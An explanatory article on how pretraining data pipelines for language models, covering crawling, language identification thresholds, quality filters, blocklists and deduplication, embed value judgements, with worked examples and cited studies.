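# How data engineers' pipeline choices shape the values of language models

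## How web text becomes training data and where judgement enters

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of existing writing, most of it from the web. Because much of the web is spam, menus, pornography and copies of other pages, developers usually run it through a pipeline first, an ordered series of programs that collect, filter and mix text. The people who write or configure these programs are data engineers, whatever their job title, and the settings they choose determine which pages a model learns from.

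Training has two broad stages. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, developers use example answers and feedback to shape how the model replies to people. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for both stages of one family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the larger model, pretraining and two short follow-on stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

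For a data pipeline, a model's values are whose language it handles well, which subjects it treats as acceptable, and which stances it takes by default. Writing good Hindi but poor Maithili is a value in this sense, and so is refusing questions about contraception. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should attend to human concerns at every stage, not just in post-training, where they write down how they want the model to behave and where people usually look for its values. It gives the definition of a quality filter as one place where developers' values enter without being stated.

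### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a small clinic puts a 400-word page about contraception on its website. To become training data, the page must first be crawled, which means that a program visits the site and saves the page. Most open training corpora begin with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its archive exceeds 10 petabytes and grows about once a month. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. The organisation cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had been trained on filtered versions of its data.

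The crawl already favours some pages over others. Common Crawl's program skips pages whose owners forbid crawling, and it ranks addresses partly by how close they are to the well-linked core of the web. A clinic's website may therefore go uncrawled for a long time if few other sites link to it.

Next, text extraction software strips away the menu, footer and advertisements and keeps the body of the page. Language identification software then labels the language of the remaining text and attaches a confidence score. The pipeline applies its first threshold to this score. A threshold is the score at which a filter switches from keeping a page to removing it. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an English corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, kept pages that scored above 0.5 for English. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a paper on a small Hindi model, required at least 0.69 for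 Hindi.

Deduplication removes pages or passages that are identical or nearly identical to others in the corpus. If the clinic copied its advice from a national health leaflet, deduplication may keep only one copy of that text, which may not be the clinic's.

The pipeline then scores the page for quality. In *Data, Data, and Data*, a lecture at Stanford, Held sorts the usual filters into hand-written rules, checks on how well a small model trained on good text predicts the page, and classifiers. A quality classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference corpus of text its makers chose as good, or by a written standard such as educational value. The clinic's page may score poorly because it is short and plain.

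Blocklists are cruder filters that remove any page containing a listed word or coming from a listed site. The list used to filter C4, an early and influential corpus, includes sexual terms that a page on contraception will contain, so that page would be removed.

The remaining text goes into the mix. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes selection, which determines which documents stay, from reweighting, which determines how much of each domain to sample. Ettinger and colleagues set their proportions by training many tiny models, each on a different mix, scoring them on test tasks, and fitting a statistical model to predict which mix would do best. The chosen mix greatly raised the share of web text on science, mathematics and software, but performance fell on 13 of 54 tasks. Mixing can also remove pages outright. In one example the team gives, the lowest-scoring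 40% of text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

The order of these steps varies. The Hindi pipeline starts with a blocklist of sites and ends with the learned quality filter. The steps themselves vary less. *CORTEX* (2026) lists language identification and deduplication in all four of the established pipelines it compares. The effect of the steps on corpus size is easiest to see in the counts Li and colleagues give for their corpus, which draws on twelve years of crawls.

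| Stage | Pages left (billions) | Share of raw pages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pages | 184.9 | 100% |
| After removing exact copies | 41.4 | 22.4% |
| After blocking listed sites | 39.1 | 21.1% |
| After rules on the form of the text | 34.2 | 18.5% |
| After learned quality and safety scores | 23.2 | 12.5% |

The first drop is less drastic than it looks because removing exact copies loses no distinct text. The later steps in the table cut the 41.4 billion distinct pages to a little over half, and the remaining pages still have to go through a search for near-duplicates and a round of sampling.

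The result in the row for rules depends on a handful of settings that most users of such rules inherit. One standard rule removes pages whose ratio of alphabetic characters falls below 0.8. It is meant to catch garbled text, but it also catches pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.26, loosened two other rules, dropped five more, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules altogether. With the customary settings, 12.7 billion pages would have survived this step instead of 34.2 billion, a difference of 21.5 billion. The team changed the settings because it wanted technical writing, and the exemption covers only technical writing, so the clinic's page still has to pass the rules.

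The scale of this removal is clearer than its benefit to models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested three rule filters from the DCLM pipeline separately, and they left 28.2%, 45.3% and 50.4% of the text. After comparing them with looser filtering, the paper concluded that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to junk. If that holds for the largest models too, keeping a bad page does less harm than engineers have tended to assume, which matters when they decide how strict a filter should be.

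### Why a threshold is a value judgement

A filter can keep a page it should have removed, or remove a page it should have kept. Moving the filter's threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every selection method into a function that scores each page and a mechanism that turns the score into a decision. Better engineering can improve the score, but choosing the threshold is a different sort of question, which philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century.

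Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The chance of being wrong in such a decision is called inductive risk, and Rudner's reasoning is known as the argument from inductive risk.

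Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument from the final verdict to earlier steps, including how scientists label data and whether they keep or discard it. Her main example is a set of rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time; in the last round, seven experts had to vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then leave the public exposed. If the pathologist calls them all cancers, regulators may impose needless rules on industry. Pathologists cannot learn which error is worse by examining the slides more closely. A data engineer faces the same kind of choice with borderline web pages, although the stakes per page are lower and there are billions more pages.

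In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 pages are pornographic and 900 are harmless. An engineer can choose between two settings of one filter.

| Setting | Pornographic pages removed | Harmless pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70 | 9 |
| Strict | 95 | 90 |

The strict setting catches 25 more pornographic pages and loses 81 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if keeping one pornographic page is worse than losing 81 ÷ 25, or about 3.2, harmless pages. Every number in the table comes from testing the filter, but testing can't settle whether that condition holds, so anyone who picks a setting is assuming an answer.

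The answer also depends on how common pornography is. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, make this precise with signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of yes-or-no decisions from noisy scores. Applied to the choice between the two settings, it gives this condition for the strict one:

cost of keeping a bad page ÷ cost of losing a good page > (good pages ÷ bad pages) × (rise in the share of good pages removed ÷ rise in the share of bad pages removed)

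Suppose a filter runs on 1,000 pages, of which 100 are pornographic, and its strict setting catches 25 more of those than its loose setting but loses 81 more harmless pages. The strict setting is worth using only if letting through a pornographic page is at least 3.24 times as bad as losing a harmless one (81 ÷ 25). If the same filter runs on 10,000 pages, of which 100 are pornographic, the strict setting still catches 25 more of them but loses 891 more harmless pages, so the break-even ratio rises to about 36. An engineer who copies a threshold to a corpus with a different share of pornographic pages therefore changes the judgement about how bad one error is relative to the other. The share can make a large difference in practice. In a tuberculosis example, Kaivanto and Steel keep the harm from each kind of error fixed and vary only how common the disease is. The best rate of false alarms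 among healthy people rises from 1.6% with American figures to 78% with figures from Lusaka province in Zambia.

The example is simplified because it treats all harmless pages as equally valuable. The harmless pages nearest the border are unlikely to be a random sample. They are more likely to be pages like the clinic's, and if those are scarce in the corpus, losing one may matter more than losing another hotel review.

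Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument in 1956, replying that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. The equivalent for a pipeline would be to keep every page, attach the scores, and let whoever trains the model choose. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Philosophers still dispute whether that reply works, but the argument about pipelines hardly depends on it, because whoever eventually trains a model must still include or exclude each page. Publishing the scores hands that decision to someone else, which may well be an improvement.

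Isaac Levi's objection, which fits engineering better, was that scientists do accept hypotheses but should let only scientific values, such as simplicity and explanatory scope, govern the choice. A data engineer might likewise say that benchmark scores alone set the threshold. But somebody chose the benchmarks, and when Ettinger and colleagues switched their test suite to favour mathematics, coding or question answering, the best mix of text changed too. Sterkenburg (2025) reaches a similar position from the theory of induction in *Values in machine learning*, arguing that some arguments that learning algorithms must embody values are too hasty, but that putting the algorithms into practice brings in value judgements anyway.

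An engineer may set a threshold without having a value in mind. Douglas observes that researchers mostly take their level of statistical significance from the tradition of their field or from a software package. For Kaivanto and Steel, the values implicit in a threshold are those that would justify it, whether or not they motivated anyone. The 0.8 in the rule about alphabetic characters is plausibly a threshold of this kind. Engineers can do better by writing down which error they prefer, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) does for its filter to remove text about AI from a training corpus. The researchers chose to catch nearly all such text, accepting many wrong removals. They flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and warned that the method was probably unsuitable for production models.

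### Three claims in one

Together, the pipeline and the argument suggest a broader claim, that engineers make these decisions as routine work and that the decisions affect whose voices and norms a model learns. This claim contains three separate assertions, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Pipelines remove text unevenly, which can be measured by comparing removal rates, the share of each group's pages that a filter removes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement with sentences in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, a list of sexual terms caught 76.8% of mentions of transgender people and 48.5% of mentions of cisgender people, while a list of slurs caught 3.5% and 5.7%. The direction of the unevenness can therefore differ between filters. The team also asked two students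 to judge inductive risk by weighing the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but there were only two of them, and the team had deliberately included many cases on which the automatic systems disagreed.

Counting removed pages cannot show that filtering changes how models behave. The missing views may still appear elsewhere in trillions of tokens, or post-training may override the effects of pretraining. The direct test is to train models that differ only in their filtering and compare their behaviour, which is expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* reports such a comparison for text about AI and concludes that this text affects how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. That makes the general idea plausible, but it does not show that losing the clinic's page, and others like it, alters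 what a model will say about contraception.

The remaining claim is that nobody owns the decision. The evidence concerns who sets a threshold within an organisation, who reviews it, and what reasons dataset creators give in interviews. Held, who worked on pretraining data for Meta's Llama models, describes many data engineers at a big company collecting and filtering datasets for particular uses. In that arrangement, someone may choose each setting without anyone choosing the combined effect. Taken literally, "nobody" is too strong, because Li and colleagues published their old and new thresholds side by side, with a reason for each change.

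## Identifying the language of a page

Software can usually identify the language of a long article in ordinary French, but it makes far more mistakes with short pages, pages that mix languages, and pages in small languages. For those pages, the engineer's settings largely determine how much text labeled as a given language a model gets, and how much of that text is actually in the language.

### How an identifier works

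Most pipelines use small classifiers that identify a page's language from short sequences of characters. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), a Facebook pipeline for many languages, used one from fastText, a free software library. The fastText developers trained it on Wikipedia and two other collections of text. The classifier cuts a page into overlapping sequences of a few characters, such as "tion" in English or "akka" in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia. It adds up how strongly the sequences point to each of 176 languages, then converts the totals into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The pipeline labels the page with the top-scoring language, or discards it if that score is 0.5 or lower. One processor core handles about 1,000 pages a second.

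The engineer chooses the language identification tool, the languages it covers, the confidence threshold, and how much text it classifies at a time. The list of languages matters because a page in an unlisted language still gets a label, often that of a related language. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) found that most of the text their model labeled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The model had learned those two languages only in Cyrillic.

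Thresholds vary a good deal. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how filters treat different kinds of website, lists the settings of several well-known pipelines, including these four.

| Corpus | Languages wanted | Identifier | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCNet | Many | fastText | 0.50 |
| RefinedWeb | English | fastText | 0.65 |
| Multilingual C4 | Many | CLD3 | 0.70 |
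| C4 | English | langdetect | 0.99 |

Each tool scores pages on its own scale, so the thresholds don't show which pipeline is strictest. Lucy and colleagues found that langdetect gives more than 90% of pages similar scores, so a threshold of 0.99 on that tool may be less strict than it looks. C4's makers could also lose pages and still have enough text. *mT5* (2020), the paper that introduced the multilingual version of C4, reports that a single month's crawl supplied plenty of English, whereas the multilingual corpus needed 71 monthly crawls because some of its languages are scarce online.

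Some engineers copy their threshold from earlier projects. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) explains its threshold of 0.5 by citing projects such as HPLT, a European collection of web text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) also uses 0.5.

A less visible choice is whether to label whole pages or single lines. CCNet gives each page one label. OSCAR, another multilingual corpus, classifies each line. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how OSCAR leaves a line unlabelled unless its score exceeds 0.8, then works out the page's language from its lines, giving longer lines more weight. Classifying by line catches a stray English paragraph, but a short line gives the classifier little evidence. The order of steps also affects the labels. Wenzek and colleagues removed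 repeated paragraphs before identifying languages, because English cookie warnings and menus had been causing the identifier to label pages in small languages as English, or to give no language a high enough score.

### Why rare languages come out wrong

Suppose 10 pages in every million are in a certain language. An identifier finds 95% of them and wrongly gives that label to only 0.01% of all other pages. From a million pages it returns 9.5 correct ones on average, along with about 100 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the resulting corpus is in the language. Caswell and colleagues give the general formula:

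share of returned pages that are correct = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the language's share of the web, r is the share of its pages that the tool finds, and f is the share of other pages that it mislabels as that language.

| Pages in the language, per million | Other pages mislabelled | Correct pages returned | Wrong pages returned | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
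| 10 | 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 95,000 | 90 | 99.9% |

Finding more of the language's pages hardly helps. Even if the tool found all ten, only 9% of the pages it assigned to the language would be correct. The rate of false alarms matters far more, and for a rare language it has to be almost zero. The pornography filter showed the same base-rate effect in a milder form. The effect tends to be missed in laboratory tests because they usually contain similar amounts of text in every language.

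### What people found when they read the corpora

Caswell and colleagues, at Google, ran into the problem while trying to build a corpus in a thousand languages. One of their language identifiers, which covered 1,629 languages, had a median F1 of 97.9% on held-out test text. F1 combines the share of text labeled as a language that is actually in that language with the share of that language's text that gets the label. They then ran a 224-language model on about 100 billion web documents and took samples of at least 100 sentences for each of 17 languages, which people who spoke the language or a close relative of it checked. For the median language, only 5.5% of the sampled sentences were labeled correctly.

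The errors were often specific to one language. Half of the supposed Oromo text consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "essa" is one of the most common sequences in Oromo. The "Varhadi" corpus was mostly garbled PDFs. Checking sentences against lists of known words raised the median to 52.5%, and a larger neural identifier, trained partly on the noisy crawl, raised it to 71.2%. Neither method was better for every language. For Oromo, a list of distinctive words reached 80% and the neural model 33%, while for Bhojpuri, which is close to Hindi, the neural model reached 83% and the word lists 4% at best. The team used only clean test sentences to measure how much good text these filters lost, so the loss on real web pages may have been greater.

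In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) examined corpora that other researchers were already using. Fifty-one volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. In 87 collections, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 nothing was. Three of the datasets consist of paired translations, so many of their failures were bad translations rather than wrong labels. The two datasets of ordinary text, OSCAR and multilingual C4, account for 20 of the 87 collections.

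Builders had missed this partly because they looked at averages over sentences. More than 63% of multilingual C4 is in eight large languages, and nearly all of that text is good. The team found 93% of sentences acceptable when it weighted languages by size, but only 72% when it weighted them equally. These estimates are rough because the team deliberately chose many small languages and some volunteers judged languages they did not speak.

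### A separate threshold for each language

*FineWeb2*, from Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, replaced the single threshold with a rule. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used GlotLID, an identifier with 1,880 languages and extra labels for garbled text and unsupported scripts. In their tests it did slightly worse than fastText's older model on smaller languages, but they accepted that in exchange for its coverage. For each language they looked at how GlotLID's scores were distributed and set:

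threshold = median score − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

The rule sets the threshold at 0.9 for Russian, about 0.82 for French and 0.3 for Swahili. To check it, the team trained small models in nine languages on text filtered at various thresholds and compared their scores on test tasks. The Swahili model scored 8.8% with no threshold, 10.9% at 0.3 and 11.6% at 0.544, even though the last setting removed 70% of the pages. The rule's threshold was in the best range for seven of the nine languages.

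Hindi was one of the two exceptions. The rule sets its threshold at 0.68, which removes more than a fifth of the Hindi pages. Models trained on data filtered near that threshold scored 9.3% and 9.5%, compared with 9.7% with no threshold, though differences this small may be noise. As the Turkish threshold rose, scores fell from 10.9% to 9.3% and then rose to 11.5%. The experiment is stronger evidence for using a separate threshold for each language than for any particular threshold.

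A threshold alone cannot fix the rare-language problem, so the team added a check for smaller languages. It listed words that occur almost only in one language, meaning that at least 85% of their uses in a reference collection came from that language. For about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents in the corpus contained none of the language's listed words. The pipeline removed those documents unless their web address pointed to the language. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, had a short word list because it shares so much vocabulary with English, and the pipeline kept pages whose addresses contained terms such as "naija" or ".ng".

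Native speakers then labelled 2,000 documents in each of three languages.

| Language | In the language before the check | In the language after | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The check worked well for Bavarian, but afterward most of the documents identified as Gilaki and nearly all of those identified as Moroccan Arabic were still mislabeled. Penedo and colleagues attribute the Moroccan Arabic result to poor training data for the language identifier.

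Even correctly labelled text can come from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of *FineWeb2*'s 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Little else may exist online in some of these languages, but developers also train language identifiers on scripture for many small languages, so the identifiers recognise scripture best. A model trained on such a corpus will learn the language largely as religious translators write it.

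### How good identifiers are in 2026

The best recent evidence is *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages. More than eighty annotators, recruited as native speakers, labelled the lines. For the languages it supports, the identifier GlotLID had an average F1 of 96.5% on a standard set of clean, professionally translated sentences, but only 68.6% on the web lines. None of the eight identifiers tested stayed above 75% on all six test sets. The web figures may still overstate the tools' accuracy, because the team used existing identifiers to find lines for annotators to label, so text that those identifiers miss is largely absent.

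OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 scored 66.6% at identifying African languages, while GlotLID, a small classifier, scored 90.6%. GlotLID had an advantage because some of the test text came from the Bible, its main training material for many small languages. On 76 widely supported languages, the gap was under two points. Newer general-purpose models may have closed the gap, but running one over billions of pages would cost far more than running a small classifier.

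### English pages that fail the English test

A builder who wants only English avoids the rare-language problem but can still lose English text. Lucy and colleagues compared filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. Pages from Asia tended to get lower English scores, even after the team controlled for topic and length. CLD2, an older identifier, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe.

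When the researchers read the paragraphs marked as not English, they found that some were in English but full of names of products, people or places outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language, on pages that switched between languages or gave a translation. If the clinic from the earlier example were in Taipei and published its advice in both English and Chinese, a filter that requires one language per page could remove both versions. The study probably understates the losses, since it included only pages that fastText had scored above 0.5 for English.

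Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that language identifiers also do worse on social media posts and on non-standard varieties of English, including African American Language.

Builders can label the language of smaller pieces of text, down to individual tokens in mixed-language text, as *MixLID* (2026) does. They can also keep the labels without filtering on them, as *RefinedGAW* (2026) does for a corpus from German academic websites. A German-only filter would have removed the corpus's Latin pages, which make up 0.3% of its web pages but 4.3% of their tokens because the Latin documents are long.

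### When a strict threshold is worth it

The argument for strict filtering is that a model learns a small language badly from a corpus full of other languages and garbled text. Kreutzer and colleagues found some support for this across 21 languages, where translation quality correlated with the share of good sentences in the training data (0.44). But it correlated more strongly with the amount of data (0.66), and most strongly with the estimated number of good sentences (0.73), which a filter can only lower. Twenty-one languages are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern suggests that losing good text can hurt as much as keeping bad text.

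Filtering by language can discard most of the good text in a corpus. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a strong neural language identifier to the noisiest translation corpora, the median share of correct text rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter removed 77.5% of the good sentences. It raised the Lingala corpus from 8% correct to 80% but left about 3,000 sentences, probably too few to train on.

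Large languages can more easily bear the loss of text from a strict confidence threshold. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a Meta translation project, set the threshold at 0.9 for languages with plenty of text and at 0.5 by default elsewhere. That is sensible for large languages, but it gives weaker protection to small ones, where pages wrongly identified as being in the language do the most damage. For small languages, a moderate threshold followed by a word-list check seems better, provided someone who reads the language looks at what each step removes.

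### Signs that the step has gone wrong

The quickest sign that pages have been assigned to the wrong language is an implausible amount of text. *FineWeb2*'s pipeline at one stage held 2 terabytes of text labeled as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online. Most of it was English and German. A later filter was meant to catch such errors by requiring common Dagbani words, but the team had taken those words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, which contained untranslated English articles. With a cleaned list, the filter removed more than 99% of the text.

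Reading 100 random lines per language will expose most serious failures, even if the reader doesn't know the language. In one of the datasets Kreutzer and colleagues audited, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers on whether a sentence was acceptable 79% of the time. Simple searches also help. Caswell and colleagues searched for letters separated by spaces, long runs of repeated characters and leftover web code, and found them in 93% of their text in Dimli, a language spoken in Turkey. A builder should also count how many documents come from a few sites, and how many contain none of the language's distinctive words.

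None of these checks detect good English that the filter has removed. To find it, a builder has to read pages that scored just below the threshold, grouped by the country of the website. If the rejected pages from India or Nigeria are mostly readable English, the threshold is too high or the identifier is the wrong one.

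## Removing duplicate text

Much of the text on the web exists in many copies. News sites reprint agency stories, companies generate thousands of pages from one template, and Common Crawl saves many of the same pages in successive crawls, called snapshots. Data engineers have to decide which of these copies to keep in a model's training data.

Which text gets removed depends on what the engineer counts as a copy. Exact deduplication removes text that matches character for character. It takes little compute, because a program can reduce each page to a short code, called a hash, and look for repeated codes, but it misses copies that differ by a date or a footer. Near-duplicate removal catches those by measuring how much wording two pages share. Semantic deduplication compares meaning. A model converts each page into a list of numbers, and pages that make the same point get similar numbers even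 if they have no sentence in common. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the English predecessor of *FineWeb2*, surveys open corpora, which use exact or near-duplicate matching.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

The usual tool for finding near-duplicates is MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997. FineWeb's version starts by cutting each page into overlapping runs of five words. "The clinic is open on Mondays" contains two of them, "the clinic is open on" and "clinic is open on Mondays". The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across the two pages, so identical pages score 1.

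Calculating s for every pair of pages would take far too long, since a billion pages form about 500 million billion pairs. MinHash instead estimates s from a short signature for each page. A hash function turns any run of words into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program applies one hash function to every run on the page, keeps the smallest result, and repeats this with other hash functions.

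Keeping the smallest number works because each distinct run across the two pages is equally likely to produce it. The pages have the same minimum exactly when that run appears on both. The chance that they agree on any one hash function is therefore s, the share of distinct runs that appear on both pages.

FineWeb uses 112 hash functions and splits the 112 results into 14 bands of eight. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. For b bands of r numbers each, the chance that a given band agrees completely is s^r, so the chance that every band fails is (1 − s^r)^b. That gives:

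probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

If two pages have a similarity of 0.75, for example, each band has a 0.75^8, or about 10%, chance of matching. All 14 bands fail about 23% of the time, so the pages match about 77% of the time. The table compares FineWeb's settings with those of RefinedWeb, an earlier English corpus.

| Similarity of two pages | Chance of a match, 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb) | Chance of a match, 450 bands of 20 (RefinedWeb) |
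|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

RefinedWeb's cut-off is sharper, but it needs 9,000 hash functions. FineWeb's developers accepted more uncertainty near the threshold to save computing power and storage.

Suppose the clinic copies a 400-word health leaflet and changes a few words. The leaflet has 396 five-word runs, and each changed word normally changes five of them. Ten scattered changes lower the similarity to 0.78, and FineWeb's settings match texts that similar 86% of the time. Twenty changes, or 5% of the words, lower the similarity to 0.60 and the chance of a match to about 20%, so a light rewrite is usually enough to make a copy count as a new text.

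Finally, the program groups matching pages into clusters. If pages A and B both match page C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. FineWeb keeps one page per cluster, chosen at random. If it doesn't keep the clinic's page, any local details the clinic had added, such as its opening hours, are lost too.

### Why developers remove copies

Much of the case for deduplication comes from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which examined four standard datasets. In C4, one 61-word passage of wedding-design advice appeared 61,036 times, even though C4's makers had already removed some duplicates. Lee and colleagues tried MinHash, with a second check on each match, and a method that finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. The second method joins the whole corpus into one string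 and sorts every possible ending of it alphabetically, which puts repeated passages next to each other. It marked 7.18% of the tokens in C4 as repeats, and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a news corpus.

The researchers then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They had each model write 100,000 samples with no prompt and measured the share of tokens that fell in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. It was 1.9% for the model trained on the original corpus and below 0.2% for both of the others. Less copying lowers the risk that a model will repeat someone's personal details. The deduplicated models predicted new text as well as the original model or better, and training them took less computation because there was less text. Removing copies also keeps test questions out of the training data, where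 they would inflate a model's scores.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) later confirmed that the deduplicated models memorise less, but added that no method catches every duplicate, partly because "duplicate" can reasonably be defined in several ways.

Most of the near-duplicates in C4 looked machine-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in cities and dates, and few people would miss them. But MinHash also matched two Wikipedia lists of winners of different television awards because they shared a template. Lee and colleagues did not study what kind of text deduplication removes or what harm that might do. They did note that credits to an author or source often recur across pages, so deleting repeated passages may remove the credit and leave the content.

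### When removing more makes models worse

A model trained on a sample of FineWeb's text, deduplicated across all 96 snapshots, scored barely higher than one trained on text with all its duplicates. FineWeb's developers had expected more deduplication to produce better models. The snapshots contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. The developers began with the newest and worked backwards, removing any page that matched one they had already kept. This left 4 trillion tokens, and the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text.

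To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that deduplication had kept and another on the text it had removed, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. When the team read the kept text, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. A plausible explanation is that good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, while much of what appears only once is junk, so removing every repeat raises the share of junk.

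The team settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately. That left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Gentler ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address, all lowered the scores. The team suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can hurt performance.

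For *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues kept one page per cluster of duplicates across all snapshots and recorded how many copies each cluster had contained. They then repeated some of the pages, a step they call rehydration. To decide how often to repeat a page, they checked what share of pages the later quality filters removed at each cluster size. In French, the filters removed the most among pages with no copies and pages with extremely many. Pages from the cluster size with the lowest removal rate appear ten times in the training data, pages from sizes with above-average removal rates appear once, and the rest fall in between. Rehydration generally improved scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had little effect. The test tasks did not measure bias or diversity, though, so we can't tell from them whose text gained from the repetition.

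Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data in which repeated documents always made up 10% of the tokens. They varied only the mix of repeats, from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated thousands of times. The models did worst between these extremes. The largest, with 344 million parameters, did worst at somewhere around 100 to 155 repeats, where it predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computing power. Larger models reached their worst point at fewer repeats.

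This is compatible with the *FineWeb2* result, because Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated documents without selecting them for quality, while *FineWeb2* repeats those that its filters tend to keep. Chudnovsky and colleagues also used models far smaller than commercial ones, and they warn against using their trend to make exact predictions for very large models. Together, the experiments suggest removing the biggest clusters of duplicates and being careful with the small ones.

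### Counting texts or counting copies

Deduplication determines whether a view's weight in the training data depends on how often it appears or on how many different texts express it. Suppose 500 websites post the same petition, and 500 people who disagree with it each write a page in their own words. All 1,000 pages pass the other filters.

| Rule | Times the model reads the petition | Pages it reads from the individual writers |
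|---|---|---|
| No deduplication, one snapshot | 500 | 500 |
| One copy per cluster across the corpus | 1 | 500 |
| One copy per cluster in each snapshot, with every page online for ten snapshots | 10 | 5,000 |
| Semantic deduplication across the corpus | 1 | Fewer than 500, depending on the threshold |

Before deduplication the two sides are equal. Afterwards the writers outnumber the petition 500 to 1. Deduplicating by snapshot leaves that ratio unchanged, because it keeps extra copies of pages that stay online across snapshots, not of pages that appear on many sites. Under *FineWeb2*'s rule the petition would count between one and ten times, depending on how the quality filters treat other pages with a similar number of copies.

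There is a good argument for counting each distinct text only once. Copying is nearly free, so the number of copies often reflects a publisher's money or persistence more than public support. A company should not get 500 times the weight for posting the same text on 500 websites. But if 500 local groups each chose to post the petition, keeping only one copy discards evidence of what people think. It also favours people with the time and confidence to write something original over those who would rather sign a shared text.

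An engineer can decide how much weight to give common documents after deduplication instead of during it. In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe Salesforce's pipeline and argue that how often a document occurs naturally is useful information, which is lost when deduplication goes too far. They also object to leaving some duplicates in place, because this gives common documents more weight before anyone has decided how to sample the data. Their pipeline records how many snapshots and how many different sites each document appeared in, and keeps several variants from each cluster. The developers then use those counts, along with quality scores, to choose what to sample. They say their tests show that frequent documents are often better, but acknowledge that published evidence is limited.

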